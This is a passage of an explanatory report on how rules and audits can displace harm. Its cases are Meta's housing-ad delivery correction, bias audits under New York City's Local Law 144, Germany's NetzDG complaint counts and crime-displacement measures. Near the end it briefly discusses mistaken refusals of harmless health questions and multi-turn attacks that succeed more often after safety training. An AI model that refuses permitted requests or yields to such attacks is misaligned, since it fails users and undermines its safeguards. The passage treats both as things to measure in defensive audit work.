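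The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list race and sex. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta tells advertisers the region of the people who see an ad but not their race, so in the tests of race, the researchers chose Black voters from some regions and white voters from others, and used the regions to work out each group's share.

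Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The corrected and uncorrected copies went to separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. The experiment tested six ads for race and for sex on three audiences each, for a total of 36 pairs.

In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it, falling below 5% in 15 of them. Sex variance had less room to improve because it was already below 5% without the correction in 15 of the other 18 pairs. The race results support the U.S. Department of Justice's conclusion, in its January 2023 press release *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, that the system would substantially reduce variance.

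Mean reach also fell by 9.82% for the corrected ads, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by an average of 12.02%. These figures reflect nearly the same result, because reaching 9.82% fewer people for the same $20 raises the cost per person by about 11%. The gap between 11% and 12.02% comes from averaging over the pairs.

### How far the results can be trusted

Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it as the average result of the corrected ads, which was 42% Black and 58% white. This is somewhat circular, because an ad is likely to look close to an average that includes it. They also checked how many people on their lists Meta had matched to real accounts. The matched audiences were 43% Black and 57% white. Using those figures as the baseline would change the race variance of any ad by only about one percentage point, so the estimated baseline is unlikely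 to explain the large fall.

The loss of reach is less certain. Separate audiences may have attracted different competition from other advertisers, although repeating each test three times reduces this risk. Declaring an ad as housing can also change more than the bids. Meta's developer documentation lists other adjustments for special categories, such as including all genders and requiring a minimum radius around a location. The researchers gave both copies the same targeting settings, but the experiment could not fully separate the effect of the correction from other effects of the housing label.

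Results may also differ in a real housing campaign. The correction took a few hours to start working, a large part of a one-day campaign. In a campaign lasting several weeks, the loss of reach could grow because the correction would apply to more of the campaign, or shrink as the system found cheaper ways to balance the audience. The results come from one state and compare only two racial groups.

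### Leveling down

The settlement's metric does not separate a gain for one group from a loss for another. Suppose men and women are each eligible for half of an ad's impressions and everyone who sees the ad sees it once. Then each of the last four rows would satisfy the settlement equally well.

| | Women reached | Men reached | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 600 | 400 | 10% |
| Same total, shared equally | 500 | 500 | 0% |
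| Men gain less than women lose | 450 | 450 | 0% |
| Leveling down | 400 | 400 | 0% |
| Both groups lose | 350 | 350 | 0% |

In the third row, total reach falls by 10%, close to the average in the experiment. Fifty more men and 150 fewer women see the ad. If the harm is missing the ad, and missing it is equally bad for everyone, the displacement rate is 150/50, or 300%. If the harm is unequal treatment, the correction has removed it and no harm has moved.

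Imana and colleagues measured the hair-product ad's reach by group and found that both groups lost viewers in four of six pairs, as in the last row. Three of those four pairs compared men with women, and one compared Black with white users. In another comparison by race, one group lost many viewers without a matching gain for the other. The researchers later corrected an error in the figures for men, but this did not change their conclusions. The results show that both groups can lose viewers, but six pairs from one ad are too few to establish how often this happens with housing ads.

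Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell made a broader case against leveling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argued that many fairness methods measure only the gap between groups, so a developer can satisfy them by leveling down, or even by making every group worse off. They called this "strict egalitarianism by default", because developers end up treating equality as all that matters without defending that view. They wanted to improve the position of disadvantaged groups, which a smaller gap does not necessarily do.

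Equality can be valuable even when nobody gains materially, for example if unequal treatment marks a group as inferior. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell considered such defenses of leveling down but concluded that it would rarely be justified in practice. They found that fairness researchers did not do the analysis needed to justify the losses. They proposed a minimum standard for every group, so that developers would have to improve results for the group that was doing worst. For Meta's ads, Imana and colleagues similarly suggested requiring that the correction not reduce an ad's total impressions.

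The objection is stronger for some housing ads than for others. A landlord with one apartment will rent it to one household whether 900 or 1,000 people see the ad. The hundred people who miss it lose a chance, but the others face less competition, and a more balanced audience gives the disadvantaged group a fairer share of the chances. A lender, however, can approve many mortgages, so someone who never sees its ad may miss a good loan without anyone else benefiting. Higher costs could also lead landlords and lenders to advertise less, an effect the experiment did not measure.

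### Job and credit ads

Meta voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit, where the settlement's targets do not apply. Imana and colleagues also ran the hair-product ad under the job and credit labels, on three audiences each. The table compares the results with their estimated baseline of 42% Black users.

| Category declared | Share of impressions to Black users | Approximate race variance |
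|---|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2% |
| Jobs or credit | 55–60% | 13–18% |
| None | 60–65% | 18–23% |

The correction was much weaker for job and credit ads, where variance stayed above the 10% limit set for housing ads. Meta may have set looser targets where no court required strict ones, but a test of a single ad cannot confirm that this is the reason. The result also does not show that the settlement moved discrimination from housing ads to job ads, because nobody measured whether job ads became less balanced after the settlement took effect.

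Meta also restricts targeting for job and credit ads, yet their audiences stayed far from the baseline. The targeting restrictions that come with the housing label are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement in the housing ads' racial balance, though they could still explain part of the loss of reach.

### Splitting the budget

The loss of reach may result from how Meta chose to meet the settlement. Imana and colleagues tested a simpler method, splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined results with those of one corrected $20 campaign aimed at everyone, again in 36 pairs. In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each racial group and each sex, at a lower cost per person.

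This is good evidence that Meta could meet the settlement's aims at a lower cost. The comparison was with the corrected campaign, not an ordinary one, so fairness may still add some cost. Equal budgets also do not guarantee equal impressions, since some groups cost more to reach.

Advertisers could not easily do this themselves. Most do not know their audience's race, and the settlement barred Meta from offering housing advertisers options that directly describe protected groups. Meta would have to divide the budget for them, using the estimates of race it already makes. Covering both sexes and all four of the settlement's racial categories would take eight campaigns, so an advertiser spending $20 would have $2.50 for each. Adding more attributes would further multiply the number of groups, as it does in subgroup audits. The researchers offer the method as a starting point rather than a finished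 replacement.

### After June 2026

Unless the parties extended it, the settlement ended on June 27, 2026, along with its coverage targets, outside reviews, court oversight and the government's promise not to sue Meta over the same allegations. However, the government had permanently given up claims from before the settlement.

Meta's help page still listed housing as a special ad category on August 10, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which records changes to the page. But the category also controls targeting and ad approval, so Meta could have kept it even if it no longer corrects delivery or keeps variance within the old limits. An outside group could check by repeating the experiment, which needed only tools available to any advertiser and a total budget of $1,440 for 72 ads in 36 pairs.

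## What published audits and transparency reports leave out

Meta had to meet numerical targets for its housing ads and send its figures to an outside reviewer. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, relies on public disclosure instead. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must commission a bias audit every year and post the results, but the law doesn't require any particular result. Its value therefore depends on how much the published audits reveal.

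### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion, but only if they replace human judgment or "substantially assist" it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, interprets this narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

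In practice, employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition. Suppose two companies license the same résumé-scoring tool. The first gives the score 60% of the weight in its decisions, and the second gives the score 40% and an interview 45%. The tool may treat applicants identically at both companies, but only the first company needs an audit. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) found that software vendors lobbied for narrower definitions while the city was writing its rules. Civil society groups asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves, but the city kept it.

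The auditor must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Checking combinations would expose a tool that accepted only Black men and white women. However, the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

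The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it will use the tool. Candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 can comply as fully as one whose tool has a ratio of 1.0. Compliance doesn't depend on meeting the four-fifths rule, although an employer that publishes a low ratio could still face a claim under other discrimination laws. The penalties, from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, are for failing to audit, publish or notify. The city therefore measures compliance by whether the documents exist, and expects publicity to reduce bias by steering job seekers away from biased tools and leading employers to choose fairer ones.

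### Null compliance

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find these documents. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
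|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such openings at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. Wright and colleagues explain why the figures do not show that more than 90% were breaking the law. They use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot find evidence of compliance and also cannot tell whether the rule applies. They list seven possible explanations for a missing document, which have different legal consequences.

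| Possible explanation | Would it be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to post it | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
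| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be easy to find |

Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may have been right.

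The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about retail or warehouse jobs. The students searched only a few months after the law took effect. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send to applicants.

### Audits that employers keep to themselves

Nearly all the published results looked good. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. They put the share above 0.8 at 96%, although their count implies about 98%. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* indicated that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8, according to *Null Compliance*. Several of these auditors also had clients who had paid to have a covered tool audited and then declined to post the audit.

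Selective publication could explain the difference. Suppose 100 employers each audit one tool, and 60 get a ratio below 0.8. If the other 40 all publish their audits but only one of the 60 does, 40 of the 41 published ratios, or about 98%, will be 0.8 or higher. Readers would conclude that low ratios are rare, even though most of the employers got one.

Employers have a reason to withhold audits with low ratios. A published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a lawsuit, and losing could cost far more than the maximum fine for not publishing, which Wright and colleagues calculate as $547,500 a year. They knew of one employer that posted an audit with low ratios in two demographic areas and later took it down. The employer did not answer their questions and may have stopped using the tool in New York. Wright and colleagues say their data are consistent with selective publication but do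 not prove it.

If the law's incentives do lead companies to withhold audits, the published record becomes less reliable. Withholding an audit would hide harm without necessarily moving any. Applicants rejected by a biased tool are no worse off because its audit is unpublished, though they lose the chance to find out about the bias.

### What 116 audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports from 31 organizations. Companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, make heavy use of applicant-tracking software, but the team found audits for only about 2% of them.

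At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is consistent with the earlier figure of 98%, which is a share of ratios rather than audits. An audit with one ratio out of 20 below 0.8 belongs to the 53%, even though 95% of its ratios are above that line. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, so an audit limited to sex would have found none for any of these tools.

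The reports were also hard to compare over time. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up to only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year if the employer still uses the tool. Some employers or auditors had posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which removed the old one from public view. In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. Without that date, readers cannot compare hiring before and after the employer began using the tool.

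### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex. Auditors leave them out of the impact ratio and report only how many there were. In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for well over half.

Leaving out applicants whose race is unknown can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from one racial group and 42 of 100 from another. The second group's impact ratio is 0.42/0.50 = 0.84, which is above 0.8. The tool also assessed 40 applicants of unknown race and selected 10 of them. The table shows how the ratio depends on the race of those 40 applicants.

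| The 40 unknown applicants | First group's rate | Second group's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 50/100 = 50% | 42/100 = 42% | 0.84 |
| All in the second group | 50/100 = 50% | 52/140 = 37.1% | 0.74 |
| Half in each group, with equal success | 55/120 = 45.8% | 47/120 = 39.2% | 0.85 |
| All in the first group | 60/140 = 42.9% | 42/100 = 42% | 0.98 |

Only the second row is below the four-fifths threshold. The published figure of 0.84 is correct for the people it covers, but it doesn't show which row is true.

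This example assumes that the auditor knows how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. The law doesn't require audits to publish that number, so Gerchick and colleagues calculated the widest possible range for each group. If a group has *A* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *S*, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies between

S/(A + x) and (S + x)/(A + x)

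Both limits assume that every unknown applicant belongs to the group. The lower limit assumes they were all rejected, and the upper limit assumes they were all selected. In the example, the limits are 42/140 = 30% and 82/140 = 58.6%. Dividing these by the first group's rate, which this method holds fixed at 50%, gives an impact ratio between 0.60 and 1.17.

Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants lacked demographic data, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this method. That is an extreme case, because the unknown applicants cannot all belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the share that could have been below 0.8 fell to 28%. The researchers doubted this assumption too, since people who decline to give their race may differ from those who give it.

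Missing data affects small groups most. If an audit includes five Native Hawaiian applicants and 50 applicants of unknown race, the true selection rate for Native Hawaiians could be almost anything. Small groups are also the ones auditors most often leave out under the 2% rule.

### Pooled data, invented applicants and the median

An employer's audit may contain little information about that employer. The law allows auditors to pool data from several companies that use the same tool, and readers usually cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all of which used tools from the vendor HireVue.

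Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity even if everyone reports honestly. Suppose one employer's tool selects 45 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, while another's selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The second employer's ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.6. The pooled figures are 95 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women, a ratio of about 0.79. If the first employer had 300 applicants of each sex instead of 100, the pooled ratio would rise to about 0.89, and the second employer could publish it without changing how it hires.

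Auditors can also use test data when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, and about 16% of the reports used it. In some, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. In others, every group had exactly the same selection rate. A tool can hardly fail such a test, and the result is almost no evidence of how it treats real applicants.

The rule for scoring tools creates another gap. An auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 16 of whom are men, it selects 4% of the women and 16% of the men, for a ratio of 0.25. The published audit doesn't show this disparity because it uses the median instead of the employer's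 actual cutoff.

These gaps would make it easy for a vendor to improve its audit results without treating anyone better. For example, it could adjust scores near the median and leave the top of the ranking alone. Gerchick and colleagues did not find that vendors had done this, but they found claims that went well beyond the evidence. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version did not seem to report the number of applicants in each group.

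### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. Most liked the aim of the law but did not think it worked well. The law places duties on employers, but vendors often hold the data. Several described vendors that resisted sharing it, and some said confidentiality agreements had prevented access.

One auditor explained that the city gave almost no guidance on how to choose the data. An auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditors said they would never do this, and the study does not show that anyone did. But a reader could not tell from a published table whether the data had been chosen this way.

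Some of the demographic data was guessed. The city's rules prohibit auditors from inferring race or sex, but interviewees said the practice continued, often based on people's names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female. Other clients argued they could not be biased because they had never collected demographic data.

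Interviews are good evidence that these problems occur, but they don't reliably show how often. The team sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits did not take part. Auditors also have some interest in finding the present rules too weak, because stricter rules would make their services more valuable.

### One problem or seventeen

In June 2025, the head of the enforcement agency told the City Council that the agency lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it. The *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) also states that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints, and describes its approach as "education-first".

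In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These potential problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits under the law.

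The 17 potential problems may involve fewer than 17 of the 32 companies, since one company can have several, and nobody has established that each problem was a breach of the law. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Neither review therefore covered employers that had published nothing, about which the least is known.

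The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. Applicants rarely know that a tool was involved, and even those who suspect it may not be able to get a complaint to the agency. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and review audits more thoroughly. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

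### What changed in 2026

The agency has since become more assertive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and that the mayor has given the agency more money and staff. The agency also has a new research and analytics division, which could help it review audits. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

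Stronger enforcement would probably produce more audits, but they would have the same gaps unless the city changed what an audit must include. The City Council ordered a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees in *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), but that law does not amend Local Law 144. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described the agency's promised improvements as something that might happen.

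Cunningham and Witt describe a Connecticut law, effective in October 2027, that borrows from New York's framework but requires only notices, not bias audits. New York only requires employers to report discriminatory effects, while an Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have such effects, whether or not they publish anything.

### Facebook's 1,704 complaints

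Germany had earlier run into a similar problem with online content. Its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to delete clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish a report every six months.

For January to June 2018, Facebook reported complaints about 1,704 pieces of content, YouTube about 215,000 and Twitter about 265,000. Twitter had far fewer German users than Facebook, so its users are very unlikely to have seen more than 150 times as much illegal content.

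The difference came largely from the design of the complaint forms. YouTube and Twitter included the German law among the options shown when a user flagged a post. Facebook put its legal form on a separate page that was hard to find. Most users instead clicked the ordinary reporting button, which asked whether a post broke Facebook's own rules, and Facebook did not include those reports in its count.

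Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million in July 2019 for publishing an incomplete report. The office said the figures gave the public a distorted picture of how much illegal content there was and how the company dealt with it. Facebook said its reports complied with the law, which it called unclear, and reserved the right to appeal. In 2021, Germany amended the law to require a complaint procedure that users could easily recognize and reach directly from the content.

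The low count does not show that Facebook left more illegal posts online. Its staff also reviewed reports made through the ordinary button, which the count left out, and removed posts that broke the company's rules. Those removals applied worldwide, while removals under German law alone applied only in Germany, so the ordinary button may have worked better for some victims. But a user who reported a post under Facebook's rules did not necessarily get a decision under German law. An illegal post that the rules allowed could therefore have stayed up without entering the statistics.

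### Whether the Digital Services Act closes the gap

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which replaced most of the German law in 2024, closes part of this gap. Platforms must offer an easily accessible way to report illegal content and publish the number of reports they receive through it. They must also disclose what they restrict under their own rules, so they cannot leave a removal out of their reports by calling it a breach of their terms. The largest platforms report twice a year, and the European Commission has introduced common templates that make the figures easier to compare.

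The count of user reports still covers only those that allege illegality. Suppose users report 100 posts as illegal and another 900 as violations of the platform's own rules, and the platform removes 300 of the 900. Its published figures must include the 100 legal reports and the 300 removals, but can omit the 600 objections it rejected unless the users appeal. A platform can therefore make complaints look rarer than they are by steering people toward reporting under its own rules.

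In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had made illegal content unnecessarily hard to report by adding steps and using confusing designs. Meta denied breaking the law. The allegation closely resembles the German one from six years earlier, but this time a specific legal duty covers the design of the reporting form as well as the accuracy of the count.

Each DSA report also covers only one platform, so even a perfect one could not show whether a removed post had reappeared elsewhere.

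### Gaps in the count and harm that moves into them

Compliance records are useful for finding where a count is incomplete. They can show that an audit left out 40 applicants or that Facebook left out an entire complaint channel, but they rarely show whether the rule increased harm in those places. Wright and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether Local Law 144 was reducing discrimination, increasing it or just making it harder to monitor.

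The most plausible case of displacement in New York involves employers that stopped using the tools. One company told the Cornell team that it had given up automated tools for New York jobs because of the law but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had also backed away, even though the city had not taken action against anyone. Applicants to these companies may now depend more on human recruiters, whose decisions the law does not require anyone to audit. The law has increased discrimination if these recruiters are more biased than the software was, and reduced it if they are less biased. The published audits will not show which happened because they don't cover the recruiters' decisions.

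## How an audit can detect harm that has moved

To find out whether New York's law moved discrimination to employers that gave up hiring software, an auditor would have to study how those employers hire now. Criminologists have looked for displaced harm in this way for decades, because critics of focused policing often object that it only moves crime to nearby streets.

### Target, buffer and control

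Researchers usually check whether policing has displaced crime by counting crimes in three areas before and after the police act. The target is the area where the police act. The buffer is where displaced crime would most plausibly go, often a ring around the target. The control is a similar area that the police action should not affect, so it shows how crime would have changed anyway.

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, combined these counts into one number, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ):

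WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

A, B and C are the numbers of crimes in the target, buffer and control areas. The 0 marks the period before the police acted and the 1 the period after.

Suppose crimes fall from 100 to 60 in the target and rise from 50 to 60 in the buffer, while the control stays at 1,000. The WDQ is (0.06 − 0.05) ÷ (0.06 − 0.10) = −0.25, so a quarter of the crimes removed from the target moved into the buffer. Dropping the minus sign gives the displacement rate, 25%.

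The control can change this result completely. In the table, the target always falls from 100 to 60 and the buffer rises from 50 to 60. The expected figures assume that, without the police action, both areas would have changed as the control did.

| Crimes in the control | Expected in target | Expected in buffer | WDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, then 1,000 | 100 | 50 | −0.25 |
| 1,000, then 1,200 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
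| 1,000, then 800 | 80 | 40 | −1 |

In the second row, crime was rising everywhere and the buffer would have reached 60 anyway. In the third, crime was falling everywhere, so the police prevented only 20 crimes in the target and the buffer had 20 more than expected. A WDQ below −1 means the intervention did more harm in the buffer than good in the target. A positive WDQ normally means diffusion of benefits.

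Bowers and Johnson attribute displacement to an intervention only if crime fell in the target area, because otherwise the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) can mislead. If crime rises in both the target and the buffer relative to the control, the WDQ is positive, which looks like diffusion of benefits. The WDQ can also mislead when the fall is small. If crime in the target falls only from 100 to 99, the same ten extra crimes in the buffer give a WDQ of −10.

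The WDQ also doesn't account for chance. If crimes occur independently, the difference between counts of 50 and 60 has a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 50 + 60). A rise of ten crimes could easily be due to chance, so the −0.25 in the example is weak evidence that any crime moved.

Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, applied the measure (WDQ) to public housing that a US federal program was rebuilding. Cahill drew two rings around each site, one reaching 1,000 feet and the next 2,000 feet, and used similar housing projects as controls. The results consistently suggested diffusion in Washington, D.C., but were mixed in Milwaukee, where some suggested displacement. Cahill recommends the WDQ to people with little statistical training, provided they treat the results as descriptive.

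### How often crime moves

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in a particular situation, such as better locks or lighting. Many evaluations checked for several kinds of crime displacement. The table gives the results as reported in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (2009), a police guide from the US Justice Department's COPS Office.

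| What might change | Number of checks | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Victim or object targeted | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Overall, displacement was about as common as diffusion, but it was more common when checks for movement between places are excluded. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared 84 times (28%) and diffusion 52 times (17%). These checks are probably the better comparison for AI systems, because harm from them often moves between groups of people, products or types of harm.

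The percentages show how often crime moved, not how much of it moved. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, displacement was usually smaller than the reduction in crime at the target. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* also warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak for confident conclusions, and recommends treating the figures only as a general guide.

Later reviews, which focused on movement between places, were more encouraging. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, covered 78 tests of policing concentrated on high-crime places and found diffusion of benefits to nearby areas more likely than displacement of crime. Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues (2020), in *Problem‐oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder*, reached the same conclusion about programs in which police tackle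 the causes of a local problem. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (2024) found that the benefits of policing disorder spread to surrounding areas. *Displacement of Crime and Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* examined 43 studies of larger areas and found that displacement was not common. These reviews probably share some studies, so their findings are not independent.

In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,919 street segments in Bogotá, Colombia, to eight months of extra police patrols, better city services, both or neither. They estimated that the treated streets had about 100 fewer crimes, while the city as a whole had about 800 more. That implies about 900 extra crimes on nearby streets and a displacement rate of 900%. But neither the fall nor the rise was statistically distinguishable from zero, so this rate means very little.

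Blattman and colleagues found displacement mainly in property crime. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (Zhong, 2024) applied a different statistical test to the same data, but found marginally significant displacement of violent crime and no significant displacement of property crime.

Crime does not always move, so an auditor should not assume that harm from an AI system does. But the crime figures may understate how often harm from online services moves. According to the COPS Office, offenders are more likely to move if they are highly motivated, know other places or methods, and have other opportunities nearby. Someone blocked by one website can open another in seconds, much faster than a burglar can learn a new neighborhood.

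### The same design for AI systems

An AI audit can use the same three parts, although most of them are not geographic areas. The table suggests choices for four kinds of requirement.

| Requirement | Target | Buffer | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure request | Erased records | Similar records that remain | The remaining records in models retrained without the erasure |
| Content rule | Banned posts on the regulated platform | The same posts and altered copies on other services | Similar posts in countries without the rule |
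| Hiring audit | Selection by the audited tool | Other stages, groups left out of the audit, and jobs filled without the tool | Similar jobs in places without the law |
| Safety test | Attacks included in the test | Other languages, longer conversations and harmless requests | A version of the model without the new safety training |

Audits of data erasure can use the best controls, because a developer can retrain the model with and without the deleted data, as in the privacy onion experiment. Audits of harm in a city lack this kind of control because nobody can rerun the year.

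A control is harder to find for content rules, because platforms often remove posts worldwide. For hiring, the control could be the same employer's jobs in another city, unless the employer changes its methods everywhere. Advertising allows a cleaner comparison, as the paired ads on Facebook showed.

Safety tests raise a different problem, because testers choose how many attacks of each kind to try, whereas police records count crimes that people chose to commit. Suppose new training cuts the success rate of single-question attacks from 20% to 8% but raises that of attacks spread over a conversation from 30% to 33%. With 1,000 tests of each kind, successful single-question attacks fall by 120 and successful conversation attacks rise by 30, so the displacement rate is 30/120, or 25%.

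Real users might make 9,000 single-question attempts and 1,000 conversation attempts a month, both before and after the training. Single-question successes would then fall by 1,080 and conversation successes would rise by 30, so the rate would be only about 3%. If users instead respond to refusals by switching to conversations until they make 5,000 attempts of each kind, single-question successes fall from 1,800 to 400 and conversation successes rise from 300 to 1,650. The rate is then 1,350/1,400, or about 96%. The model is the same in all three calculations, so an auditor needs records of real use as well as test results.

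Even correct counts may not be comparable. The COPS Office advises police to measure the volume of displaced crime first, then its severity and the harm it does. If a project prevents burglaries but causes the same number of petty thefts, the displacement rate by volume is 100%, yet most people would still call the project a success. An auditor who finds that a model gives less dangerous advice and more mistaken refusals should likewise report both numbers before combining them.

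### Choosing buffers in advance

An auditor has to choose the buffers before the intervention starts, partly because the calculation needs a count taken before then. If nobody measured how often a model refused harmless health questions before its safety training, a refusal rate of 5% afterward could be a rise, a fall or no change. If companies have time to prepare for a rule, the count should also come from before the rule was announced. Platforms had a year to prepare for the Take It Down Act, so a count from the week before the deadline could already include some of the Act's effects.

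Choosing buffers in advance also protects against selective reporting. Suppose an auditor checks 20 buffers, none of which the rule has affected, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An auditor who wanted to find displacement could report only the buffers with false alarms, while a company that wanted to deny it could report only the rest. Blattman and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their distance bands in a written plan. The bands were up to 250 meters from a treated street, 250 to 500 meters, and farther away.

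The COPS Office gives three criteria for a good buffer. There should be a reason to expect crime to move there, though it need not be next door. If police clear drug dealers from a park, a similar park several blocks away may be a better choice than the surrounding houses. The buffer should also be free of other interventions that could change the count. Finally, it should be large enough to capture the crime that moves but small enough for the change to be noticeable. Ten extra crimes are a 20% rise in an area that normally has 50 but only 0.2% in one that has 5,000.

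How long an audit measures harm matters as much as where it measures. Carvalho and Guerra (2025), in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, studied 3,423 police roadblocks in Fortaleza, Brazil, each lasting about five or six hours. Violent crime nearby fell by 35% during an average roadblock and rose by 6% immediately after it ended, but was lower again two to three days later. Over the whole period, the later reduction canceled out the rise. Someone who stopped counting a few hours after each roadblock ended would have found displacement, but would have found none by counting for a few more days.

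An auditor who checks only a fixed list of buffers will miss harm that moves elsewhere. To look for it, the auditor can keep part of the budget for an open search through complaints, user forums and unusual test results. The auditor should then use new data to test whatever turns up before calling it displacement.

### Small increases in many places

Displaced harm is hard to detect when it spreads out. Suppose a large platform removes a type of harmful post and 400 such posts reappear, four on each of 100 smaller sites. Each site normally has 100 of these posts a month, with a standard deviation of 20. Four extra posts are a fifth of a standard deviation, so no site looks unusual.

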